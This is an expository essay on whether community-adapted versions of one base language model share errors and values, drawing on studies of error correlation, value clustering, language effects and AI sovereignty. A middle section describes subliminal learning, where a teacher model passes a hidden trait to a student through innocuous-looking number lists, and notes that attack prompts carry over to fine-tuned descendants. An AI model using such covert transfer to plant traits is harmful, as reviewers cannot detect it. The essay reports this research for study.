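Average scores don't show whether two models make the same mistakes. Gajendra and Airavata, two of the Indian models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, both descend from Llama 2 and got 55 and 48 percent of the questions about customs wrong. With those error rates, the share of questions that both models missed could be anywhere from 3 to 48 percent. To measure the overlap, researchers need each model's answer to each question, and leaderboards already hold such records for hundreds of models.

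Hossain and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They trained two copies of a Qwen model to judge which of two answers was better, changing only the random seed. The copies' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If two versions were each wrong 10 percent of the time, they would both be wrong on about 4.4 percent of questions with the copies' correlations, and on 3.2 percent with the average for different models. Communities also use different data, which should make their versions differ more. But small judges like these were right only about 62 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and errors that come from near-guesses are less likely to coincide, so a more accurate pair might have a higher correlation.

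Gorbett and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared models within and across five families, such as Llama and Qwen. They had 15 models assess true and false claims and used simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when they were from the same family and 8.9 percent when they were from different families. With another type, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent within them. Differences in accuracy between pairs outweighed the difference in correlation. However, developers often pretrain each size in a family separately, so models in a family are not versions of one checkpoint.

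Older experiments also suggest that the starting model has some effect, but their results differ on how large it is. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that models' errors became less correlated as their training methods differed more. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that fine-tuning one model several times with different seeds produces little diversity, and combining the resulting models brings only marginal gains. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022), the errors of models with different pretraining overlapped less than those of models with the same pretraining, but combining them did not work significantly better.

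Security research offers more specific evidence that descendants keep their ancestors' weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites experiments in which prompts designed to make a particular pretrained model misbehave worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed for unrelated models did. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that a model's similarity to its original parent falls with each round of fine-tuning but remains detectable. Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION, which adapts Llama and Gemma, so it could still have weaknesses that began in either of those models.

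All this makes it likely that versions of one base model share more errors than unrelated models do. It doesn't establish a number, and the illustrative 0.6 could be much too high or much too low.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Versions can also come to resemble each other after they separate, if one model generates training data for another. Builders check such data for bias, but they can miss subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

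Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Hadley and Gultepe used much the same set-up in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). They gave a "teacher" model a fondness for an animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and kept 30,000 lists. When they trained a "student" copy of the original model on these lists, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often.

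The first results suggested that teacher and student had to begin as the same model. Hadley and Gultepe explain this by accidental connections in a model's weights, through which a preference for owls slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so learning those numbers also pushes it towards preferring owls. As this explanation predicts, adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made the transfer stronger, by a factor of 1.9 for a Gemma model and 1.3 for a Llama model.

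Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that preferences can pass between models without a shared starting model, so the risk may not be confined to versions of the same base. They used small models for which they could vary the starting weights, the pretraining text and its order, the size and the architecture. Preferences still passed between models that differed in each of these ways.

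When students trained on lists of numbers, transfer was usually far stronger between copies of the same model. Among the small Pythia models, 97 percent of students that shared the teacher's original model preferred the animal more strongly than any student in the control group did, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When the student's starting weights and data order both differed from the teacher's, the figure was 19 percent, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, a common way to train a small model from a larger one.

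If a community has a foreign model write its examples, the community's own model could therefore acquire traits that no reviewer would find by reading those examples. The risk is probably greatest when both models have the same base. If dozens of communities had the same model write their examples, their models might all acquire the same trait. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models far smaller than a national one. They cite other work on the subliminal transfer of misalignment, but didn't test whether a false belief or a habit of overlooking moral questions passes on in this way.

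### Moral mistakes have no answer key

Every correlation above depends on someone knowing the right answer. A pharmacist can settle whether two medicines interact, but no one has the same authority to settle whether the daughter should go to Toronto. Even hiring has this problem, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, because people disagree about who deserves an interview.

Researchers often treat human judgments as the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers that people had compared for safety. On average, the models disagreed with the recorded human choice 29 percent of the time, and their disagreements had a correlation of 0.60, the figure used as an illustration above. The models may share a moral blind spot, or they may have noticed something the raters missed, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between the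 two. Likewise, separately built models could agree on values because they share a mistake or because several developers reached a sound conclusion.

If researchers took the majority's view as correct, they could not find some moral errors. In much of the world in 1750, an answer key based on respectable opinion would have marked opponents of slavery as wrong. Researchers could instead use the decided cases that a community might attach to its constitution, and check whether two versions depart from their own communities' decisions on the same cases, for example by both overlooking the maid's day off. This would show where a version fails to follow its community's judgment, but not where that judgment is wrong.

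A consistency check can find some errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two models that accept both share an error. Researchers could ask two community versions whether the daughter may go against her parents' refusal and, in a separate conversation, whether she must obey it. If both versions said yes to both questions, they would share a failure of reasoning, whatever the right advice is. But the check can't detect a version that gives the same bad advice every time.

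## Whether separately built models are more independent

Two community versions can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their base model. Suppose two Llama versions give the same advice in 80 percent of value conflicts. If models from unrelated companies agree 75 percent of the time, the shared base adds only five points, and a community that moved to another base would gain little independence. If unrelated models agree only 50 percent of the time, the shared base adds 30 points and matters much more. Pairs of community versions should therefore be compared with pairs of separately built models answering the same questions. It also helps to know how much people differ on those questions, since everyone tends to agree when a question has only one sensible answer.

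### Twenty-one models and 15,000 people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, most of them at Meta, prepared 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel tips, and three answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced. About 70 percent of the requests used one of the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. Each participant read 20 requests in a local language and, for each one, chose a favourite from the three prepared answers and a fourth by Llama 3.3.

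The models answered the same requests freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it 1 if it was more secular or self-expressive, 0 if more traditional or survival-minded, and 0.5 if neither. In every country, people's scores centred near the middle, with a substantial share in each corner of the map. When they answered in English, all 21 models scored almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

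Some of the spread among people is noise. Each person's score on one dimension rests on roughly seven requests, and choosing among the three prepared answers at random would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores look steadier because they average over all the requests. But noise can't explain why every model falls on the same side of the human average. People also chose from prepared answers while the models wrote their own, and someone who picks a pious answer might not have written one.

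### Giving people something to choose between

This clustering also affects the preference data that communities collect, because builders usually generate the answers people compare by running one model several times with some randomness. The resulting answers differ far more in wording than in values. Of the sets of four answers produced this way, only 15 percent included at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent included at least one that expressed survival values.

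Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and the community's members would want the reply to mention faith. If all four answers are secular, the members can only choose the best-written one. Adding answers from other companies' models doesn't help much if those answers are secular too.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues have one model write all four answers together and instruct it to represent diverse values. Each answer then makes a similar one less likely, so they call the method negatively correlated sampling. It raised the two figures to 60 and 53 percent.

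To test whether deliberately varied answers helped training, the researchers took opening messages from PRISM, a preference dataset, and had GPT-4o mark whichever answer better fitted a chosen value. They then trained two Llama chat models on these preferences. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value about as often as chance. With deliberately varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The models could evidently already write traditional answers but seldom did so by default. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the outcome, the experiment doesn't show that a traditional community would recognise the result as its own.

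The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 percent include a written reason. But a model still generates the options, so a devout family in Kerala can reject an answer meant to sound devout but can't add a better one.

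### Eleven models in sixteen languages

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the secular lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured how much the language of a request matters compared with the choice of model. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political and social topics. The models came from nine developers in the United States, Canada, France, China and South Korea.

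For every combination, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones. A simple classifier learned to separate that model's supporting passages from its opposing ones, then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them. The average position of the neutral passages is the model's neutral point. For example, if a model's neutral passages about immigration are closer to its supporting passages in Thai than in Spanish, its neutral point has shifted with the language.

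Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in neutral points, topic for 26 percent and model for 12 percent. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was consistently more conservative. The models largely shared this pattern. The average of ten models predicted the remaining model's pattern with a correlation of 0.61, so a South Korean model and a French one tend to shift in similar ways when a user changes from English to Turkish. In a separate test, all 11 models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, and all made the supporting case more readily than the opposing one.

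A builder who tests a Thai version in Thai and its base model in English could therefore credit local training with a change that the Thai prompt alone would have produced. That change isn't necessarily towards Thai opinion, either. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the differences between languages matched known cultural differences no better than chance.

The fivefold ratio of language to model applies to only 12 percent of the total variation. The other 88 percent came from differences between prompts within the same language and topic. All the models received the same translated phrases, so one odd translation could move them all together, which would look like a shared outlook. Replacing a phrase with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain a good part of the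 language effect, though probably not all of it.

The method may also understate differences between models. Each model supplies its own supporting and opposing passages, so two models could have identical neutral points even if their cases against immigration were very different.

### Votes at the United Nations

A government that pays for a domestic model may expect it to reflect the national outlook. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested this expectation on three American models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and one Chinese model (DeepSeek). Chupilkin gave each model 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted since 1946 without unanimity, and asked it to support, oppose or abstain without assuming that it represented any country.

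Chupilkin placed the models and countries on a single scale with a method that political scientists use for national voting records. The method gives more weight to resolutions that separate blocs of countries. For 2001 to 2025, all four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. The three American models were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France. DeepSeek supported 36 percent of the resolutions that China and Russia backed and the United States opposed, while GPT-5 supported 96 percent.

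GPT-5's position doesn't amount to sympathy for Russia. One of those resolutions, on the right to food, passed by 187 votes to 2. A model that judges only the text will readily approve of feeding people, but a government also weighs legal and strategic consequences. The ranking also depends on the measure, since simple agreement puts the American models closest to China. Each model answered each resolution only once, in English and in a single word. Still, the results support Chupilkin's conclusion that who owns a model is a poor guide to its positions.

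The models' rates of support for the resolutions also count against a single outlook common to all models. GPT-5 supported 97.3 percent of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5 percent, Claude 77.8 percent and DeepSeek 37.8 percent. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) likewise found that models from different regions judged prominent political figures differently, as did Chinese models for domestic users and those for international users. Models seem to agree most on everyday advice and less when a question names a politician or country, perhaps because developers pay more attention to such questions.

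### Why models converge

Most developers start from much the same web text and use a lot of English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 40 percent of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, are in English, compared with about 90 percent of Llama 2's pretraining documents. For models whose makers publish no such figure, Takase and Honda had each model write 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and counted the texts in each language. All the models they compared were weighted much more heavily toward English than Common Crawl is.

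Models trained on similar text may pick up similar views. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew, and suggests overlapping pretraining data as a cause. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four separately built models made nearly the same errors about 300 writing systems. It attributes this to the web text they share, but the models might also have learned from one another.

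Many developers train on other models' answers, a practice called distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found strong signs of it in most of the models it tested. The exceptions included Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) looked for habits that a task doesn't require, such as an optional step when using a tool. A shared unnecessary step suggests shared training data, because two models are less likely to arrive at it independently than at a necessary one.

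Word-for-word overlap is another clue that separately built models may not be fully independent. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models a set of open-ended requests. Asked for a short advertisement for phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Across all the requests, average similarity in meaning between different models' answers was 71 to 82 percent. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any answers to the same request will resemble each other. In their stricter comparison, some excess similarity remained, but much of the original effect disappeared.

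Developers also pursue similar aims in later training. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, labelled 5.6 million items from public datasets by whether they had cultural content. The share that did was 65 percent in a multilingual pretraining dataset, 12 percent in one for supervised fine-tuning, 18 percent in one for preference optimization and under 1 percent in one for reasoning. Mathematics, code and science took up much of the later data. These figures exaggerate the drop, because the researchers labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the rest. Even so, a developer who relies on such datasets includes little in later training that would distinguish the model from those of competitors.

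It is hard to say which cause matters most. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) argues that when models do reflect their makers' values, instruction training is the more likely source, since developers probably didn't deliberately reshape web-sized data. But *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the makers of DeepSeek-V2 filtered out text that reflected specifically American views, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with the United States.

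### Routes to more independence

In the table, V(b, c) is the value profile of a version built on base model b with community input c.

| Route | What it changes in V(b, c) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different base | Replaces b and keeps c | Repeating the adaptation and the tests |
| Continued pretraining | Adds local text to c, which can weaken the influence of b | A computing cluster and a large body of text |
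| Local preference data | Adds judgments to c on the subjects they cover | Annotators' time |
| Training from scratch | Removes b, unless borrowed data bring its influence back | All the text and computing that b would have supplied |
| Combining several bases | Averages over several b | Adapting and running every model |

Changing the base model is usually the easiest way to seek independence, but the effect depends on the kind of checkpoint. In Bladon and Bent's test of how much models favour China, six of the seven pretrained-only models scored within 0.6 log-odds of one another. They set the seventh aside because it seemed to have had some chat training already. The chat versions of the four Chinese models spanned 3.6 log-odds. On that subject, a team that swaps one chat checkpoint for another may change its model a lot, but in a direction set by another company, so the swap is more useful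 for testing independence than for gaining it.

Continued pretraining works, at least for adding knowledge. Takase and Honda compared Japanese models, including Swallow, which its builders adapted from an 8-billion-weight Llama chat model. On one Japanese quiz, Llama scored 27.5 and Swallow 65.5. Sarashina, a model with only 3 billion weights that was originally trained on a large amount of Japanese, scored 68.2. Across the models, scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of computing used to train on Japanese text, whether that training came at the start or later. Starting from an existing model therefore did not reduce the Japanese training needed for cultural knowledge.

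It did save money elsewhere, because scores on mathematics and general subjects rose with the total computing used in training, whatever the language. Adaptation can also weaken other skills. ABEJA's Japanese version of Qwen gained on all the cultural tests, but its score on mathematics problems in Japanese fell from 76.0 to 32.8. None of these tests measured the models' values.

Preference data address a community's values more directly if its own members supply the data. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) cites an experiment in which models learned a community's everyday morality more accurately from its members' annotations. But ordinary comparisons often record judgments about other qualities. When Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for their choices in PRISM conversations about values and controversies, only 11.4 percent mentioned values, while 55.7 percent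 mentioned helpfulness. People didn't reliably mention values more often when the answers differed more in values.

Yao and colleagues instead had participants rank the values at stake and then write their own answer. A model judged 95.3 percent of the answers consistent with the ranking, but only 84.5 percent when the researchers swapped the top two values. The ranking therefore contains some information about priorities that an unranked list would leave out. This method also doesn't limit people to options written by a foreign model.

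Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove an inherited lean with general-purpose data, and far fewer might be enough if the pairs were chosen to differ in values. Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on education and country. At those rates, if each comparison took two minutes, 100,000 would cost roughly 93,000 to 300,000 dollars in wages. For most communities, paying for comparisons looks like a better use of a limited budget than paying for more computing.

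Training a model from scratch separates it most completely from existing models, and historians have tried this on a small scale to get models without modern views. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes a model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, for about $1,440 in computing. It imitated the period's style much better than a modern model did, but it was less coherent. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to suitable answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers.

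Keeping outside influence out of these models also takes considerable effort. Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, was trained on text from before 1930. Its builders scanned their sources with older text-recognition software because newer AI systems can insert modern facts, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) even restricted the vocabulary of their example answers to words from the historical sources. National projects are rarely so strict. Apertus was not built on a foreign model, but it learned partly from ChatGPT conversations and a Chinese model's ratings.

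Combining models built on different base models helps only with leanings that the base models don't share. Suppose a community would support the daughter's choice in 40 percent of cases like hers, and versions built on three base models support it in 70, 80 and 90 percent. Their average is 80 percent, which is no closer to the community's figure than the middle version is. The same limit applies to factual errors that the models tend to share.

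Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tested the variety of answers in creative tasks such as listing uses for a rope. At the more random of two settings, five models each gave answers similar to, on average, about half of those a group of people had given, while a second group of people gave answers similar to 89 percent of them. Combining the models' answers covered more of the first group's answers, but each added model helped less, and the total stayed below the second group's.

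Models can do better together if they respond to each other. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had two models discuss whether behaviour fitted a culture's norms, with another model as judge. Their debate was more accurate than asking one model once, and its accuracy varied less between cultures. The gain is plausible because different models did best on different cultures. But each test case had a known answer, which a debate about the daughter's scholarship would not have.

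Another approach is to give each community its own model and have another model merge their answers in proportion to each community's share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that this assumes each community's model represents its community well, which is difficult to test.

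## What surface diversity still protects

Supporters of community versions often defend them as a kind of insurance against one developer's mistakes reaching everyone. When the versions descend from one base, the insurance is weaker than it looks:

1. Any AI that many people consult will sometimes be wrong, about values as well as facts.
2. Local variation limits the damage only if communities don't all fail together, and if people can notice a failing arrangement and leave it.
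3. Versions of one base model share its priors and errors wherever local training hasn't worked against them.
4. Many versions of one base therefore give less protection than their number suggests.

The conclusion is only comparative, so ten versions might still protect people better than one. Nobody has measured how much the errors of different communities' versions overlap. The idea that safety comes from variety and the freedom to leave is much older than AI.

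### Mill and Nozick on trying something else

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people are fallible and that most of their truths are half-truths, so they should be free to try "different experiments of living" as long as they don't injure others. He accepted that custom is evidence of what earlier people learned, but argued that their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or what they learned may not suit someone whose circumstances differ.

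Variety also helps people see their own faults. Mill thought that a person usually first notices "the imperfection of his own type" by meeting someone different. Parents in a village where everyone feeds honey to newborns may blame an occasional death on fate until they meet people who never do this and whose babies don't fall ill in the same way. Mill credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths" and worried that Europeans had begun to read, hear and see the same things. He contrasted Europe with China, which he inaccurately called stationary, but his argument doesn't depend on that contrast.

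Robert Nozick built a political theory around a similar idea. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a framework in which people can found communities of almost any kind, join those that admit them and leave those they dislike. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a summary of his argument, gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity. Outsiders have no grounds to stop them as long as the Amish hold nobody captive.

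Nozick contrasts having planners try to design a good society with starting from many candidates and filtering out the bad ones. Filtering takes less knowledge, because people can often recognise a bad arrangement without being able to describe the ideal one. In his framework, residents do the filtering by living in a community and then staying, changing it or moving out.

Which models survive depends on the candidates as well as the filter. If ten models all undervalue the same people, users who switch freely among them will never find one that doesn't. Nozick also lists ways the real world falls short of his theoretical model: moving is expensive, learning about other communities takes effort, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Switching to another chatbot takes almost no money or effort, so for AI the main obstacle is information. Many people would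 ask the chatbot whether they had reason to switch, and its answer can't reveal a fault that nobody has found.

### Ten communities and one blind spot

Imagine ten farming regions in ten countries that adapt the same base model. Their constitutions differ on faith, family and free speech, but none mentions the foreign workers who come for the harvest, live on the farms and seldom use the model. A farmer asks how to organise picking in 38-degree heat. If the pickers are local, the base model recommends stopping at noon in 90 percent of runs. If they are seasonal workers, it does so in 40 percent. (These numbers, and those that follow, are invented.)

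No region wrote training examples about seasonal workers, so most of the ten versions keep roughly the same gap. One adds a prayer for the harvest, and another adds a proverb about the sun. An official who checks one version against the other nine finds that they agree.

A tester could expose the fault by asking the model the question twice and changing only who does the picking. This needs no answer key, but the tester has to think of seasonal workers as a group worth testing, and a region that had thought of them would probably have mentioned them in its constitution. Asking the model which groups to test may not help either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where a model that tests its own software is likely to overlook the flaws it missed when writing it. It also cites evidence that models acting as judges favour models that resemble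 them, which is a reason not to let one version audit another.

Hospital records could reveal the harm even if nobody suspected the model. Suppose each region has 1,000 seasonal workers, and four a year would get heatstroke with good advice but eight do with the model's advice. One region's eight cases would be weak evidence, because with a true rate of four, chance alone would produce eight or more about one year in twenty. If the ten regions pooled their records, they would have 80 cases where they expected 40, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in ten million.

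But people in the regions have to know that four is the normal number. They might learn this from records that predate the model, if hospitals noted which patients were seasonal workers, or from an eleventh region that uses an unrelated model or none. Without such a comparison, eight cases a year would seem normal for a harvest.

Someone who talks to the workers, such as a nurse, a priest or a union organiser, needs neither statistics nor access to the model to find the fault. If each of the ten regions had an independent one-in-ten chance a year of finding it this way, the chance that at least one would find it in a given year would be 65 percent. Ten communities protect people better than one here, but only because they have ten sets of nurses and organisers. The region that finds the fault also has to tell the others. The chance of finding it falls if the nurses all consult versions of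 the same model about what to look for.

The gap could be easy to repair once someone has identified it. Results from other targeted training suggest that a few hundred examples about seasonal workers might close much of it, and the same examples would probably work in all ten versions. A region that instead switched to one of the other nine versions would gain nothing.

### Whether people catch what their models miss

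That example is deliberately unfavourable, because the pickers have little power to make anyone notice the harm, and no price rises when ten regions keep them in the sun too long. Shared mistakes can fade faster when their effects prompt a correction. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. On the first day their choices were as concentrated as theories of monoculture predict. How long the concentration lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to those choices. If everyone books the same haulier, it fills up and some customers go elsewhere.

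People may also have to supply the variety themselves. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments in which language models kept behaving alike even when differing earned higher rewards, while human players found ways to differ.

Human judgement is a less independent check than it seems, though. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. So we should compare ten similar versions of a model with real officials and doctors, who share many prejudices, rather than with ten independent minds. Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. They also see an advantage in it, because discrimination may be easier to detect when every decision comes from one algorithm than when many algorithms interact. Similarly, an auditor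 who finds a fault in one version knows where to look in the other nine.

One of Hedden and Raghavan's reassurances about shared algorithms doesn't carry over to advice. When firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, a shared algorithm can change who goes without a job but not how many people do. People don't compete for good advice as they do for jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan leave fields such as medicine to later work.

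Hedden and Raghavan take an objection about learning more seriously. In their model, people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone abandons it and nobody discovers the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan compare this with a population split into groups that see only their own members' results. They prove that, over a long enough period, the split population identifies the better option more often, because bad luck in one group doesn't lead the others to abandon it.

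All the groups in this model start with the same small sample of results and still benefit from separate experience, which is encouraging for versions of one base AI model. But the groups are free to choose either option, whereas regions whose advisers rarely suggest stopping at noon will rarely try it. The benefit also depends on someone comparing all the groups' results, so communities would have to publish theirs.

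Hedden and Raghavan add that a few people who don't follow the recommendation can be enough to prevent the failure. Mill also thought that in an age of conformity "the mere example of nonconformity" was a service. A farmer who always stops at noon, whatever the model recommends, could teach the regions more than an eleventh version of the same model.

Even switching to another company's model may provide less independence than it appears to, because accurate models from different companies tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern among language-model agents in financial markets, where using more providers didn't address the main cause of shared failures. The paper recommends that regulators audit correlations across whole populations of models, much as they monitor risks that many banks share. For the ten regions,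 an auditor could put the same questions to all ten versions and to several unrelated models, though this would still miss the seasonal workers unless someone included them.

### Control of the model and content of its values

Another defence of community versions is that a community with the weights can retrain the model. On this view, that ability matters more than the fact that the model may have inherited many of its values. Suppose one community rents a foreign chatbot and agrees with nearly all its answers, while another owns a version and objects to a tenth of them. The next update may change the answers the first community liked, and it would have no way to restore them, whereas the second can retrain its version to try to fix the answers it dislikes.

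Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in a 2025 column for the Taipei Times that where a model was trained matters less if a country can run it locally. Running a model locally does protect a country from suppliers that raise prices, change terms or withdraw a service. It helps less with a blind spot in the model, because owners correct only the faults they have found.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes a fully open and sovereign search system, argues that weights alone may not give an organisation enough control. The makers of open-weight models often keep their training text and methods private. Builders can retrain a Chinese model to stop denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, but passing their tests doesn't show that they have removed every unwanted behaviour. They could test for the Tiananmen denial because they already knew about it, but nobody in the ten regions knew to test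 for seasonal workers.

Control may therefore matter more than present content for a community that has good ways of finding faults, and much less for one that doesn't. Control also takes continuing work, because a community that wants to keep up with better models has to periodically adopt a new base and repeat its corrections.

Shared descent doesn't make a community's values inauthentic, either. Indonesian and Moroccan Muslims share a religion that began in Arabia, but it is still fully their own. Mill thought a person's impulses could be fully the person's own even though culture had "developed and modified" the nature those impulses express.

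This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses community versions as fakes, but it doesn't address the protection argument. Two communities can sincerely hold the same mistaken view, so neither can warn the other. Base models also change much faster than religions, and many projects may replace theirs at about the same time. Mill saw that pressure to conform can coexist with constant novelty, "provided all change together". If a dozen national projects moved to the next Qwen in one year, any new fault in it would reach all of them, and few would still have the old model's advice for comparison.

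### What local versions provide anyway

Surface diversity has value apart from any protection against shared mistakes. Its most obvious benefit is access. A grandmother who speaks only Javanese can't ask an English chatbot about her medicine, but a version that answers in Javanese helps her even if it has the same values as Llama. It can also address her the way someone her age expects, and she doesn't have to apologise for her language or wait for a grandson to translate. People reasonably care about being treated this way, whatever advice the model gives about family duty.

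Community versions also have the practical benefit of fitting local law. Indonesian families may divide an estate under Islamic, customary or civil law, and a model that defaults to the civil code will mislead many of them. If the company running the model is Indonesian, its users can also sue it in an Indonesian court.

A local version can also be more legitimate if people had a say in its rules. *Thomson* (2026) describes a sovereign model whose developers rejected commercial companies' constitutions and chose one from an open project that invites public contributions and debate. They call alignment to that constitution "an aspiration rather than a solved problem". People can have good reason to accept rules they helped write, but they also need to know how closely the model follows them.

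A version that a government accepts as legitimate isn't always good for its users. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which helped prompt Korean work on national models. Japan does claim the islands, so a version that left this out would fit the Korean government's position better but leave Koreans less well informed.

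Access adds some protection, because people can report a fault only if they can use the model and someone at the company can read their complaint. The ten regions might first hear from the seasonal workers through a model that works in the workers' own languages.

### Sovereignty as a product

Critics say that companies exploit the wish for these benefits by selling dependence as autonomy, a practice they call "sovereignty washing". In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereignty. They found that the products often rearrange, and sometimes deepen, a country's dependence on these companies. OpenAI's programme for countries, for example, lets a government adapt the company's models to local needs but not inspect or modify the underlying systems. Smaller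 firms sell local alternatives, but most of those that localise models build on American open-weight models.

Yew and colleagues compare it with twentieth-century oil concessions. Foreign companies in the Middle East spoke of partnership and national progress and trained local people to operate their machinery, but kept most engineering and research elsewhere. Countries that later nationalised their oil still needed foreign experts. Similarly, Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and governments that build national models with its NeMo software need a licence to deploy them, which starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because oil companies came to buy a resource, while AI companies say they are supplying one.

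They also question the promise to preserve cultures. Scale AI, which employs people to label training data for multilingual models, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu. A model can improve a language's standing while the people who label data in that language gain very little.

Defenders reply that buyers get real benefits, and Meinhardt and colleagues agree that many of these products keep citizens' data in the country and give local developers their first access to advanced chips. Their policy brief recommends that governments choose their dependencies carefully instead of trying to end them, since no country can make everything itself. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which published the brief, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four authors is a consultant to Google. The brief criticises all of these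 companies, but its advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers also suits them.

*Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. It proposes an index that adds weighted scores for four pillars, including computing, control over models and "normative alignment", which covers local languages and values. The total can hide a low score on normative alignment, which is the problem critics worry about. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on the other three pillars and 0.1 on normative alignment gets 0.7 overall, the same as a country that scores 0.7 on all four.

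Yew and colleagues suggest a more useful check, separating skill with one vendor's tools from skills that would still apply after a change of vendor. A government could ask whether its own staff can retrain the model without the supplier's software. If they can, "sovereign" is a fair description of who controls the model, but it isn't evidence of where the model's values came from.

### The case for a shared base, and the risk of harmful values

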